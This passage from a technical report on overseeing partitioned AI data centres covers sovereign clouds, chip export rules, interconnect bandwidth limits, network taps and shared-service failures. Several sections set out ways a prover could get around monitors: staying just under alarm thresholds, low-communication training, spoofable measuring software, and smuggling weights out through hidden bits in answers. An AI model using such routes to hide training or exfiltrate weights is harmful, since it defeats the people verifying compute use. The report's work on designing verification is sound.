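2. Two of them combine their shares. If each can be reached 80 percent of the time at night, at least two of the five are available 99.3 percent of the time. Two specific people would both be available only 64 percent of the time.
3. The login immediately alerts the security team and starts a record outside the partition.
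4. The account closes after four hours, and its users can't extend it.
5. The security team reviews the record the next day, and the laboratory issues a new password.

The emergency account should not be able to decrypt stored weights or move the boundary between partitions. Repairing a server rarely requires these permissions, and an attacker who can fake an emergency would want them.

### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

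Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built a large working example of separate administration, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, mainly for European customers who worry about American control. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* (2026) reported its opening in January, with a first site in the German state of Brandenburg and an investment of €7.8 billion.

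Ordinary AWS regions share some systems, including account management and billing. According to AWS's *Design approach*, the European cloud has its own, so an account from elsewhere in AWS doesn't work there. Only staff who live and work in the EU may operate it, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a German parent company with three subsidiaries, which employ the staff, own the infrastructure and hold the certificates that identify its services.

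The cloud therefore does well on the first question in the checklist, but less well on others because it still depends on Amazon. Global AWS teams still write the software, so an update could introduce a flaw or hidden function. According to a report from The Register, reposted by SoylentNews, the European staff have a replica of the source code needed to maintain the services. That should help them continue without the American teams, but they would also need enough people who understand the code. Some operational data, such as system metrics, also leaves the EU.

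Amazon also keeps much of the formal authority. It remains the ultimate owner of the German parent company, as Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough?* points out. One of the two managing directors also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. AWS has appointed a board of five EU citizens, two of them unaffiliated with Amazon, but its role is advisory. AWS has also hired an outside auditor to check the cloud against a framework that AWS wrote.

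### How US law reaches a European subsidiary

Under the U.S. Code, as amended by the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. According to BSA, a software industry group, control generally means having either the legal right or the practical ability to get the data.

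Legal scholars at the University of Cologne concluded in a study for Germany's interior ministry that US authorities can reach data held through a German subsidiary if an American parent has ultimate control, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. AWS replies that it can hand over only what it is technically able to access. It also says it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting such disclosures in 2020. That record suggests these disclosures are rare, but it doesn't rule out an order.

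Customers can reduce the risk by holding their own encryption keys, so that AWS can't read their files. The Cologne scholars warn that US courts might penalise a provider for locking itself out of data it had a duty to preserve, but a penalty wouldn't enable AWS to read the files.

Encryption keys give less protection while a model is running, so AWS then relies on its Nitro System, hardware and software designed to keep even AWS staff out of customers' machines. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would let staff in. Customers still have to trust that later versions will be as secure.

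American law could also interrupt a service. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) describes how US sanctions in 2025 cut officials of the International Criminal Court off from Visa, Mastercard and several online marketplaces, including Amazon's. AWS says its European cloud can keep running without any connection outside the EU. That would keep the service running if a cable were cut, but an order telling Amazon to stop serving a customer would be harder to deal with, because the German managers would face conflicting demands from their owner and EU law.

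The European Commission proposed a law in June 2026 that would grade cloud services for sensitive public contracts by their independence from foreign states. Each level adds to the one below:

| Level | Main added requirement | Commission's estimate of public data contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity, which may have a foreign owner, hosts the data in the EU | About 70 percent |
| 2 | No foreign state can access the data or switch off the service | About 20 percent |
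| 3 | No foreign state or company controls the provider | Under 10 percent |
| 4 | No foreign control over components, and the highest European security certification | About 1 percent |

Amazon's ownership would normally keep its European cloud out of level 3, however well its staff run it. The proposal has exceptions, including one for providers from approved countries, but Propp thinks the condition on service interruptions could still exclude American companies.

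European-owned providers can be subject to foreign law too. Canadian prosecutors have ordered the French provider OVH to supply data in a criminal case, and OVH acknowledges that it complies with the US CLOUD Act. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. A customer can choose which governments have legal power over its provider, but probably can't find a large international provider that is subject to only one.

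### Government-only and disconnected clouds

A government-only cloud restricts who can be a tenant, but the government doesn't necessarily run it. AWS GovCloud, for example, serves US agencies and their contractors, but AWS operates it. FedRAMP, the US authorisation scheme for such services, focuses on security. Propp notes that foreign companies can qualify for its highest level.

A customer can have exclusive use of hardware without having full control over it. AWS can install a Dedicated Local Zone in a data centre the customer chooses and reserve it for that customer, but AWS still manages the machines. On the checklist, the customer gains control over the building, while AWS keeps most of the administrative rights.

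A disconnected cloud goes further because it has no network link to its supplier. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that the customer or a contractor can operate. The supplier can't log in or switch it off remotely, and a court can't make the supplier hand over data it has no way to reach. But the customer still needs software updates and spare parts. If sanctions stop the supplier from providing them, the machines keep running, but their known flaws don't get fixed.

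El Capitan, Livermore's classified supercomputer, comes closer to complete separation because it serves a single government, which owns it and vets its users. That government still depends on the companies that made the chips and wrote the firmware.

### American chips in the United Arab Emirates

The United States has a different kind of authority over AI clusters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where it controls the supply of chips but not the land. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which a group led by the Emirati company G42 would build. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Two months after the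 announcement, Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) noted that the two governments were still working out the security measures.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency that licenses chip exports, relaxed its rules for the UAE in July. G42, its cloud division Core42, and Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, have similar permission for their own sites there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Most other buyers in the country still need a licence for the most advanced chips.

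The permission for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless the agency renews it or they "become U.S. companies". Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the date as 6 April, while Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a clause that gives 10 April. The rule doesn't define a US company. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how G42 could meet it.

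The two kinds of site leave each government with different rights:

- **Sites that G42 runs.** An Emirati company can administer the machines and decide which jobs to accept, but it depends on American chips and much American software. Refusing licences would stop new chips from arriving without switching off those already installed. By itself, this gives Washington a strong say in how fast the cluster grows and very little in what it runs tomorrow.
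- **Sites that American companies run.** The company administers the machines, and US law can demand the data it controls. The UAE has authority over the building, the power supply and everyone who works there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to compel disclosure or change operations, and that expensive sites give them leverage in a dispute.

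Chip rules also depend on who owns the buyer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. Purchase records don't show who rents time on the chips, so an overseer who wants to enforce such limits also needs the operator's tenant records.

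A change of ownership could change which governments can legally demand a company's data, even if no servers move. If G42 became American, US authorities could demand data that it now offers to keep outside their reach. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch for sovereign data centres. One possible compromise is to place only the sensitive parts of G42 under American control, with a separate board. The checklist would help test such a plan, since a separate board would achieve little if the same engineers administered both parts.

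A licence also can't remove the risk of physical attack. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS said in September that it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its UAE zones. Rules that keep data inside one jurisdiction should therefore allow a second copy at another site in that jurisdiction, or customers may lose all their data in one attack.

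People familiar with the Abu Dhabi project told Reuters that it will probably become a network of sites across the country, though G42 said work was going as planned. Spreading the machines out would make them harder to destroy but would give an overseer more buildings to inspect and more links between them to control.

### Whether separate oversight is worth the gaps

Separate overseers are most useful when their interests differ. The evaluator has no reason to help the laboratory meet a release date, and a customer has no reason to let the operator read its records. Dividing oversight between the head of training and the head of product is a weaker check, because one chief executive can overrule both. It can still catch mistakes and limit what a dishonest employee can do, but it can't stop the chief executive from breaking a promise the company has made.

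Limited mandates also reduce the harm that a careless or hostile overseer can do. The laboratory can more easily accept an outside evaluator if her authority is limited to one partition. Sometimes local law requires separate oversight. Propp reports that the Dutch government cited the CLOUD Act when it blocked an American takeover of the company that operates the national identity system.

The main drawback is that each overseer may assume someone else is watching what lies between the partitions. When staff carry a disk from the training partition to the customer servers, each side may expect the other to check it. The same can happen with spare servers and shared cooling. Every transfer between partitions and every shared component therefore needs a named owner.

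A second problem with uneven rules is that people can take work to the most lenient partition. In the laboratory, a researcher whose program fails review for the training partition could have an agent run it in the sandbox, where nobody reviews agents' code. This difference is tolerable because the sandbox holds no valuable weights, but it would not be if someone copied a sensitive model there.

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The proposed European law gives member states much discretion over which contracts need which level, so similar data could get different protection in different countries. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They note that a scheme for AI suppliers to the federal government would cover only companies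 that choose to take part. They also found that security gaps were more common where a regime was weak in institutional capacity, requirements, verification or enforcement. Dividing oversight among many small bodies could leave several with too few inspectors to carry out checks.

Separate overseers can also respond too slowly. Suppose an intrusion affects three partitions and staff need 30 minutes to reach each overseer, one after another. In those 90 minutes, an intruder could send out 675 megabytes through a connection capped at 1 megabit per second, or 67 terabytes through an uncapped one at 100 gigabits per second. The laboratory can avoid most of the delay by letting each overseer immediately close the crossings into her own partition and letting the security team close every crossing.

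Giving each partition separate authority over its daily work therefore seems worthwhile, but all partitions need the same minimum rules for their most dangerous activities, such as copying model weights. Someone also needs to see all the partitions at once and have the power to order a stop, but not to run jobs or change software.

### What an overseer needs to see across partitions

Total computing work is the clearest example of something that no single partition's records show. Suppose a regulator requires notice of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Assume that each accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

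The laboratory trains a model for 90 days on 2,048 accelerators in the training partition, which takes about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Staff then move the checkpoint to the customer inference partition and train it for another 90 days on 1,536 accelerators, adding about 4.8 × 10²⁴. Each partition's overseer can truthfully report a figure below the threshold, but training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which required a notice.

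An overseer with a view across the partitions can catch this if she receives four kinds of record:

- **Accelerator hours.** Every hour should appear as a job, as idle time or as a repair. The laboratory's 4,096 accelerators have 98,304 hours a day between them, so if the records account for only 95 percent, about 205 accelerators are doing something that nobody has reported.
- **Model history.** Each training job should record a hash of the checkpoint it started from and of the one it produced. This lets her add up work on the same model in different places.
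- **Crossings.** She needs the total data sent out from all copies of the weights, along with every disk that staff carried.
- **Changes of control.** These include server transfers, merged partitions, new administrators and each use of emergency access.

She doesn't need customers' questions, research code or the weights. The records she does need would still show a competitor when the laboratory is training a large model and how busy its service is. They should reach her through a one-way connection, and her system should have no login to any partition, or it would become another shared route between the partitions.

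The records also come from the laboratory's own control plane, whose administrators could falsify them. Comparing the reported hours with electricity meters would expose some large discrepancies, but an outsider who distrusts the laboratory needs evidence its administrators can't forge.

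## Showing outsiders that a partition is not training large models

A partition's wiring can give a distrustful outsider stronger evidence than the operator's records can. If the accelerators in a partition can't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together, the outsider mainly has to check the links between them. The party making a claim about how its chips are used is called the prover, and the party checking the claim is called the verifier. The prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator, or both might be governments.

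The proposal is to split the accelerators into small groups, with fast links inside each group and slow links outside. The slow links would hamper joint training but barely affect inference, as the first section explains. The cap on traffic in and out of each group is an interconnect limit. Unlike an egress limit, it also applies to traffic between groups inside the partition.

### From the Fixed Set to groups of 128 chips

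Kulp and colleagues proposed a scheme called "Fixed Set" in a 2024 RAND report. Each chip would communicate at high speed only with a preauthorised set of others, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A similar proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would have allowed less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the set. Ansari considers building such a restriction into chips speculative, but expects that operators could soon impose limits with external network equipment.

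Scher and Thiergart (2024) took that second route in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their example is a group of 128 chips whose outside link can carry the text of questions and answers but not gradients. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The verifier would need physical access to the site and a way to monitor it, but would not need to see the prover's code.

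The size of the group matters because the limit doesn't restrict training inside it. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier, 128 accelerators would need 6.2 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while 1,000 would need only 289 days. But very small groups can't serve the largest models, since one copy may be spread over dozens of accelerators or more.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts 10 seconds, each group has to send and receive about 134 GB/s. In the earlier egress example, a 72-GPU rack that serves the model sends out only 1.44 megabytes per second (MB/s), about 90,000 times less.

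The inference figure is for bare tokens crossing the boundary. Chatbot services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Adding that formatting inside the rack would raise its output to 144 MB/s, so an operator should add it outside the boundary.

### Four GPUs in two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested these assumptions on real hardware in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. The servers had neither NVLink nor InfiniBand. A small program on each server reported the server's network traffic to a database every 15 seconds.

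For training, they adjusted two existing language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and a smaller Mixtral model. The software split each model across all four GPUs, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients at every step. For inference, they ran a text model with 70 billion weights, an image generator and a video generator.

The paper gives some speeds in megabytes and others in megabits. A byte is 8 bits, so 1 MB/s is 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s):

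| Traffic between the servers | In bytes | In Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s | 16,000 to 24,000 |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo), during bursts | 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s | 1,200 to 1,600 |
| Proposed hard limit | 1 MB/s | 8 |
| Image generation, at its peaks | About 700 kB/s | 5.6 |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s | 0.08 |

In another comparison, training traffic is about 1 GB/s, still around 100,000 times that of text inference. Video generation needed less bandwidth than image generation because each clip took so long to compute.

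The 1 MB/s limit leaves little room for images. The servers handled one image request every two seconds, so a server that produced images twice as fast would probably exceed the limit. The 72-GPU rack in the DeepSeek example would exceed it with text alone. The verifier and prover therefore have to set the limit to suit the group's size and kind of work.

They also have to be careful not to confuse megabits with megabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default of 1 to 10 Mbit/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s) in their outline of how the two sides would negotiate. The lower end of that range would slow image generation, while the upper end is slightly looser than the limit they propose in their results.

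They then tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. Each of the two servers trained its own copy of the 8-billion-weight model for 500 steps before combining their changes. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still easily triggered the alarm, which they had set to respond to sustained traffic above 1 MB/s.

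### Training under the limit

Detecting DiLoCo on a fast link does not show that a slow link would stop it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the 1 MB/s limit would keep prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no DiLoCo run with the limit in force.

A 1 MB/s limit would have slowed the ordinary training run by a factor of about 2,000, because its ten terabytes take about 83 minutes to send at 2 GB/s and 116 days at 1 MB/s. That is well above the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of a prohibitive one. But the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours to send at 1 MB/s, so a prover who switched to DiLoCo would have needed about 20 times as long as the original run.

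The prover could also have avoided the alarms by sending data more slowly. A second alarm goes off when a server sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. At a steady 0.5 MB/s, a server sends 1.8 gigabytes an hour, which triggers neither alarm. One exchange of the 16-gigabyte model then takes about 9 hours. The servers could keep training during the exchange, but the changes they received would be hours out of date.

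The limit is much more effective for a very large model, because each exchange takes longer:

| What a group sends in one exchange | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to all 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 4.4 hours | 16 seconds |
| Changes to all 671 billion weights | 1.34 TB | 15.5 days | 22 minutes |
| The same, if 2 bits per weight were enough | 168 GB | 1.9 days | 3 minutes |
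| Changes to 1 percent of 671 billion weights | 13.4 GB | 3.7 hours | 13 seconds |

If each step took 10 seconds, a group would complete about 1,600 steps between exchanges of the smaller model, roughly three times as many as in the DiLoCo experiment. With the larger model, it would complete about 134,000 steps between exchanges, and the groups could exchange their changes only five times in 90 days. Their copies of the model could then drift too far apart, as they could with the disk deliveries between sites described earlier. Nobody has published a full-scale test of this.

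### Whether better training methods will defeat the limit

Several critics expect interconnect limits to lose their value as low-communication training improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Google DeepMind research that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and calls the long-term usefulness of the Fixed Set questionable. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says such methods would make it hard for a verifier to tell how many chips are working together.

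These objections are very strong against the earlier limit of 1 GB/s, since ordinary training in the 2026 experiment used only two or three times that bandwidth and the DiLoCo bursts would have stayed within it. They are weaker against a limit of 1 MB/s. Even after a hundredfold reduction in traffic, the DeepSeek example would need about 1.3 GB/s, over 1,000 times the limit. To train such a model at nearly full speed, a prover would need methods that cut traffic by a factor of more than 100,000.

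A prover who accepts slower training needs a smaller improvement, so the verifier should review the limit whenever researchers publish a better method. The verifier can lower the limit only if customers' traffic still fits under it.

### Small models, reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning

The limit does not prevent the training of small models, because one group can train them alone. In 90 days, 128 accelerators can perform about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is enough to train a model with about 58 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each training token. A verifier worried about a dangerous specialised model of that size needs a different check.

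Partial fine-tuning reduces how much data the groups have to exchange. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the additional weights amount to 1 percent of a 671-billion-weight model, the groups can exchange changes every 3.7 hours, or every 22 minutes at 0.1 percent. Such training can give an existing model new skills, so a partition that holds a powerful model could improve it considerably without exceeding the limit.

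Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem. Eleven groups could generate attempts at a task and send them as text to a twelfth, which would train the model on them. The eleven groups' outgoing traffic would look like answers to customers. The twelfth group would have to send back new weights from time to time. At 1 MB/s, this takes 15.5 days for the full DeepSeek model but only hours for a small set of additional weights.

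The prover may also have a faster way to return weights to the groups. Even an honest operator has to load a model into each group before serving it, and this far exceeds the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either exempting rare bursts or passing weights through a server that the verifier trusts, where software checks that the group is allowed to receive them. A general exemption for incoming bursts would also suit a prover running reinforcement learning. Using the trusted server is much safer, particularly if the verifier also counts how often the prover loads a new version. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning and LoRA for later research and accept that the limit may not prevent them.

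A prover might also avoid exchanges altogether. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a system of several models, each trained separately for one kind of question, with a router that picks which model answers. Chips training one of these models have no simple way to detect that it is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to be weaker than a single model of the same total size, so they suggest lower thresholds to account for this method.

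### False readings and uncounted links

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable". The measuring program runs on the prover's own servers, so an administrator could change it to report whatever the verifier wants to see. The program also covers only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. A prover with separate storage and management networks could send gradients through those.

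The prototype is therefore useful for a company that wants to check itself or make a voluntary commitment, but it gives little assurance against a prover who cheats. It also used only four older GPUs, small models, and none of the production methods that spread one copy of a model over many servers. The experiments are good evidence that the two kinds of traffic differ greatly, but much weaker evidence for any particular limit in a large data centre.

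A stronger version would put the limit in hardware that the prover's administrators can't reconfigure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, built a prototype in 2026 in which a network card with its own processor enforces the limit on each tray of accelerators. The verifier would have to control the card's firmware and physically prevent the prover from replacing the card. A simpler option is a link that can't run faster than the agreed speed.

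Inspectors would then trace every cable that leaves a group. Traffic to shared storage has to count towards the limit, because one group can write its gradients to a file and another can read them without any direct connection between the groups. Wireless equipment and disks that staff carry between racks can also bypass the limit, so the verifier needs cameras or seals as well.

### Network taps and the Secure Gateway Device

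An interconnect limit shows only how much data moves, while a network tap copies the traffic itself so a verifier can compare it with the work the prover has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging a random sample of the data that servers or chips exchange. Computers that both sides trust would then check whether the declared work could have produced the sampled data.

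Taps on the links between accelerators would reveal the most, but they are difficult to build. The fastest links are often part of the accelerator's own package, so tapping all of them would require changes to proprietary hardware. Even for optical cables, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter diverts some of it. The traffic also has to be readable, so if the accelerators encrypt their links, as the SL5 standard requires, the prover has to share the keys with the checking computers.

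The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues designed, instead taps the connection between the data centre and the outside world. An answer to a customer would pass through it like this:

1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message. Where the replacement has to be unpredictable, it uses a random number that the prover and verifier generate jointly, so neither can choose it.
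2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. The verifier's processor computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything on that line, so the prover can confirm that nothing except hashes leaves.
5. The prover stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers rerun the work and compare the results.

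The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If the prover has falsified 0.1 percent of them, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one falsified record. Both sides have to agree on exactly what the hash covers, because network equipment can change a packet's headers in transit. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from the entire packet to only its contents.

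The design's main advantage is that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier trusts its own hash processor, and the prover relies on the splitter to reveal any leak. Both still have to trust the facility that reruns the work, and the verifier needs to know that no other cable or radio link leaves the site.

The device also can't detect what happens inside the data centre. A prover could secretly train a model there and then try to smuggle it out in the answers sent to customers. Like the output checks described earlier, the reruns leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 Mbit/s, or 5 MB/s, enough to remove a 1-terabyte model in under three days. More exact reruns would reduce the leak. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a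 demonstration in a few months.

### Attested workloads and flexHEG cluster limits

Attestation, in which chips sign evidence about the software they run, could give a verifier much more information. Baker and colleagues describe chip-signed certificates that show which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. With these, the verifier could distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary inference, which it can't do reliably from traffic volumes. A certificate can also be limited to an agreed fact, such as the total number of training operations, so that the model and data stay secret.

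In return, the verifier has to trust chips that the prover owns and can physically attack. Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the security features of well-known companies' chips. Some chip flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government might also distrust the chips' designer or manufacturer. Certificates must cover all the work, because otherwise a prover could show only the harmless jobs.

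Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the checks in a separate processor next to the accelerator and seal both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Any attempt to open it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule that lets chips run without detailed checks of their work if they belong to a small enough cluster.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how the separate processors could enforce such a limit. Before a job starts, each processor receives a list of the devices its accelerator may send data to. It encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure and gives the decryption key only to devices on that list. An accelerator that isn't on the list can still be plugged into the network, but it can't read the data it receives.

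This fixes the number of chips in a cluster more firmly than cabling does, because connecting another cable doesn't help the prover. But it still relies on low bandwidth to the outside, since two permitted clusters could otherwise train one model together. If the bandwidth limit is too loose, they could do so with DiLoCo.

FlexHEGs are also the furthest from use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that versions built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in the most advanced AI development. Replacing existing network cards with flexHEG versions could be faster. Petrie and Aarne also think a determined state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

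| Method | What the verifier learns | What the verifier has to trust | What the prover has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit | How much data enters and leaves each group | The device that sets the limit, and inspections for other links | A limit that may interrupt legitimate work |
| Secure Gateway Device | Hashes, and whether sampled traffic matches declared work | Its own processor, the rerun facility and inspections for other links | Storing all the traffic and producing samples of it |
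| Attested workloads | Agreed facts about code, data and models | The chips' designer and manufacturer, and their resistance to the prover | Approved software on every chip |
| FlexHEG cluster limit | That each cluster is small and has a slow outside link | The enclosure, its processor and their makers | Hardware whose rules others may be able to change |

The last entry could be a serious obstacle, because the same processor that enforces a cluster limit could also require a licence for the chips to operate, which would let whoever issues the licences switch them off. Petrie and colleagues propose that changes could need approval from several governments, and that small clusters could remain usable without a licence. An interconnect limit gives the verifier much less power over the prover, so a company or government may find it easier to accept.

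### A limit for the hypothetical laboratory

The laboratory in the earlier sections has 1,536 accelerators for customers, enough for 12 groups of 128. At 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator and two bytes per token, a busy group sends out 2.6 MB/s. The laboratory and the regulator might therefore agree on a limit of 3 MB/s in each direction and require separate approval for loading a model.

In the previous section, the laboratory stayed below the reporting threshold in each partition by training a model with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations in one and then continuing in the other. Under the limit, a single group could add only 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, so the total would remain below 10²⁵. If all 12 groups worked together, they could exchange a terabyte of changes 23 times in 90 days. The regulator can't assume that such training would fail, so she should also rerun a random sample of the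 declared work.

She can check the limits without seeing customers' questions or the weights, but checking them would not reveal machines the laboratory has failed to declare. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so a government that wants assurance about a whole company or country also has to track where the chips go. Baker and colleagues also suggest protected channels through which whistleblowers could report a hidden site or a falsified meter. These channels need no new hardware.

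Someone also has to maintain the limits. If the laboratory and the regulator manage all 12 limiting devices from one server, a faulty update to that server could cut off every customer at once, and an intruder could lift every limit.

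## Shared services that carry failures between partitions

A bad update that cuts off all 12 groups of accelerators at once is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several partitions because they share a dependency. Many such dependencies don't appear on a network diagram, so an operator has to look for them deliberately.

### Mapping the dependencies

The search takes five steps:

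1. For each partition, list what it needs to keep running, what it needs to start a new job or server, and what staff need to repair it. The answers often differ. A running job may not need the login system, but the engineer who has to fix it does.
2. Trace each entry further down. The login system may need a database, which needs name resolution, the service that turns a machine's name into its network address.
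3. Mark everything that appears under more than one partition. Mark separate copies too if they run the same software, take data from the same source or have the same administrators.
4. For each marked entry, ask what happens if it stops, if it gives wrong answers, and if an attacker controls it.
5. Give each partition its own version, reduce the dependency, or accept it and name someone responsible.

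Guo and Tomlinson describe a management zone that includes job scheduling, name resolution, identity management, provisioning and monitoring, which is a starting list of shared services. The operator has to add power and cooling to this list.

| Shared service | If it stops | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and login | Staff can't log in to make repairs | He can impersonate any administrator |
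| Name resolution | Machines lose one another once their saved addresses expire | He can direct connections to his own machine |
| Time | Clocks drift until machines reject valid certificates | He can make expired credentials work again and confuse the order of log entries |
| Scheduler | No new jobs start | He can start jobs in any partition |
| Network controllers | Current settings usually remain, but nobody can change them | He can connect the partitions |
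| Software and firmware updates | Known flaws stay open | He can install his own code everywhere if he also has the signing key |
| Storage | Training stalls when it next needs data or saves a checkpoint | He can delete files, and read any that the storage system can decrypt |
| Monitoring | Faults and intrusions go unnoticed | He can hide his activity and use the monitoring software's access to each server |
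| Staff | Repairs wait | One dishonest person can act on both sides of a boundary |
| Power and cooling | Machines shut down, often within minutes | He can shut down or damage machines in every partition |

A component's name or main purpose is a poor guide to what depends on it. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty change in July 2025 to a control plane cluster that mostly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the servers that answered users, so ChatGPT's search had many more errors for about 35 minutes.

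Disconnecting a single cable can be just as disruptive. Nine days later, staff at a Google data centre disconnected the active network switch that served the control plane during a planned equipment replacement, according to Pingoru's (2025) copy of Google's report. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists login, key management, secret storage and computing among the services disrupted in that region, each for about two hours.

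In the hypothetical laboratory, each partition has its own management network and administrators, but all four still get firmware from the same chipmaker, oversight from the same security team and power from the same building. The laboratory can't sensibly remove these overlaps, but it can limit the harm they cause, for example by installing new firmware in one partition first.

### How a small shared cause dominates

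Suppose two partitions each fail with probability 0.001 in a given month. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same month with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. Now suppose that 5 percent of each partition's failures come from a service they share, and that this service always takes down both:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

With the shared service, the chance that both partitions fail at once is about fifty times higher than if their failures were independent, and almost all of it comes from failures of that service. Making everything else in both partitions ten times more reliable would reduce the total by less than 2 percent, while halving the shared failures would nearly halve it. Adding a third partition that uses the same service wouldn't help. The chance that all three fail would be 1 in a billion if they were independent, but with the shared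 service it is still about 1 in 20,000.

The 5 percent is hard to measure. If an operator's records show 20 failures, one of which came from a shared service, the true share could plausibly be from 0.1 to 25 percent. The chance of a joint failure would then be between about 0.000002 and 0.00025. Finding and removing a shared dependency is therefore more useful than refining the estimate.

The calculation also applies only to accidental failures. An attacker will look for the shared service, so the operator should ask how hard it is to take over rather than how often it fails.

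### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 12 June 2025, one faulty record disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy of the program with its own database. The failure developed like this:

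1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. It installed the new version region by region, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual rollout didn't reveal the fault.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds.
3. In each region, the program read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.
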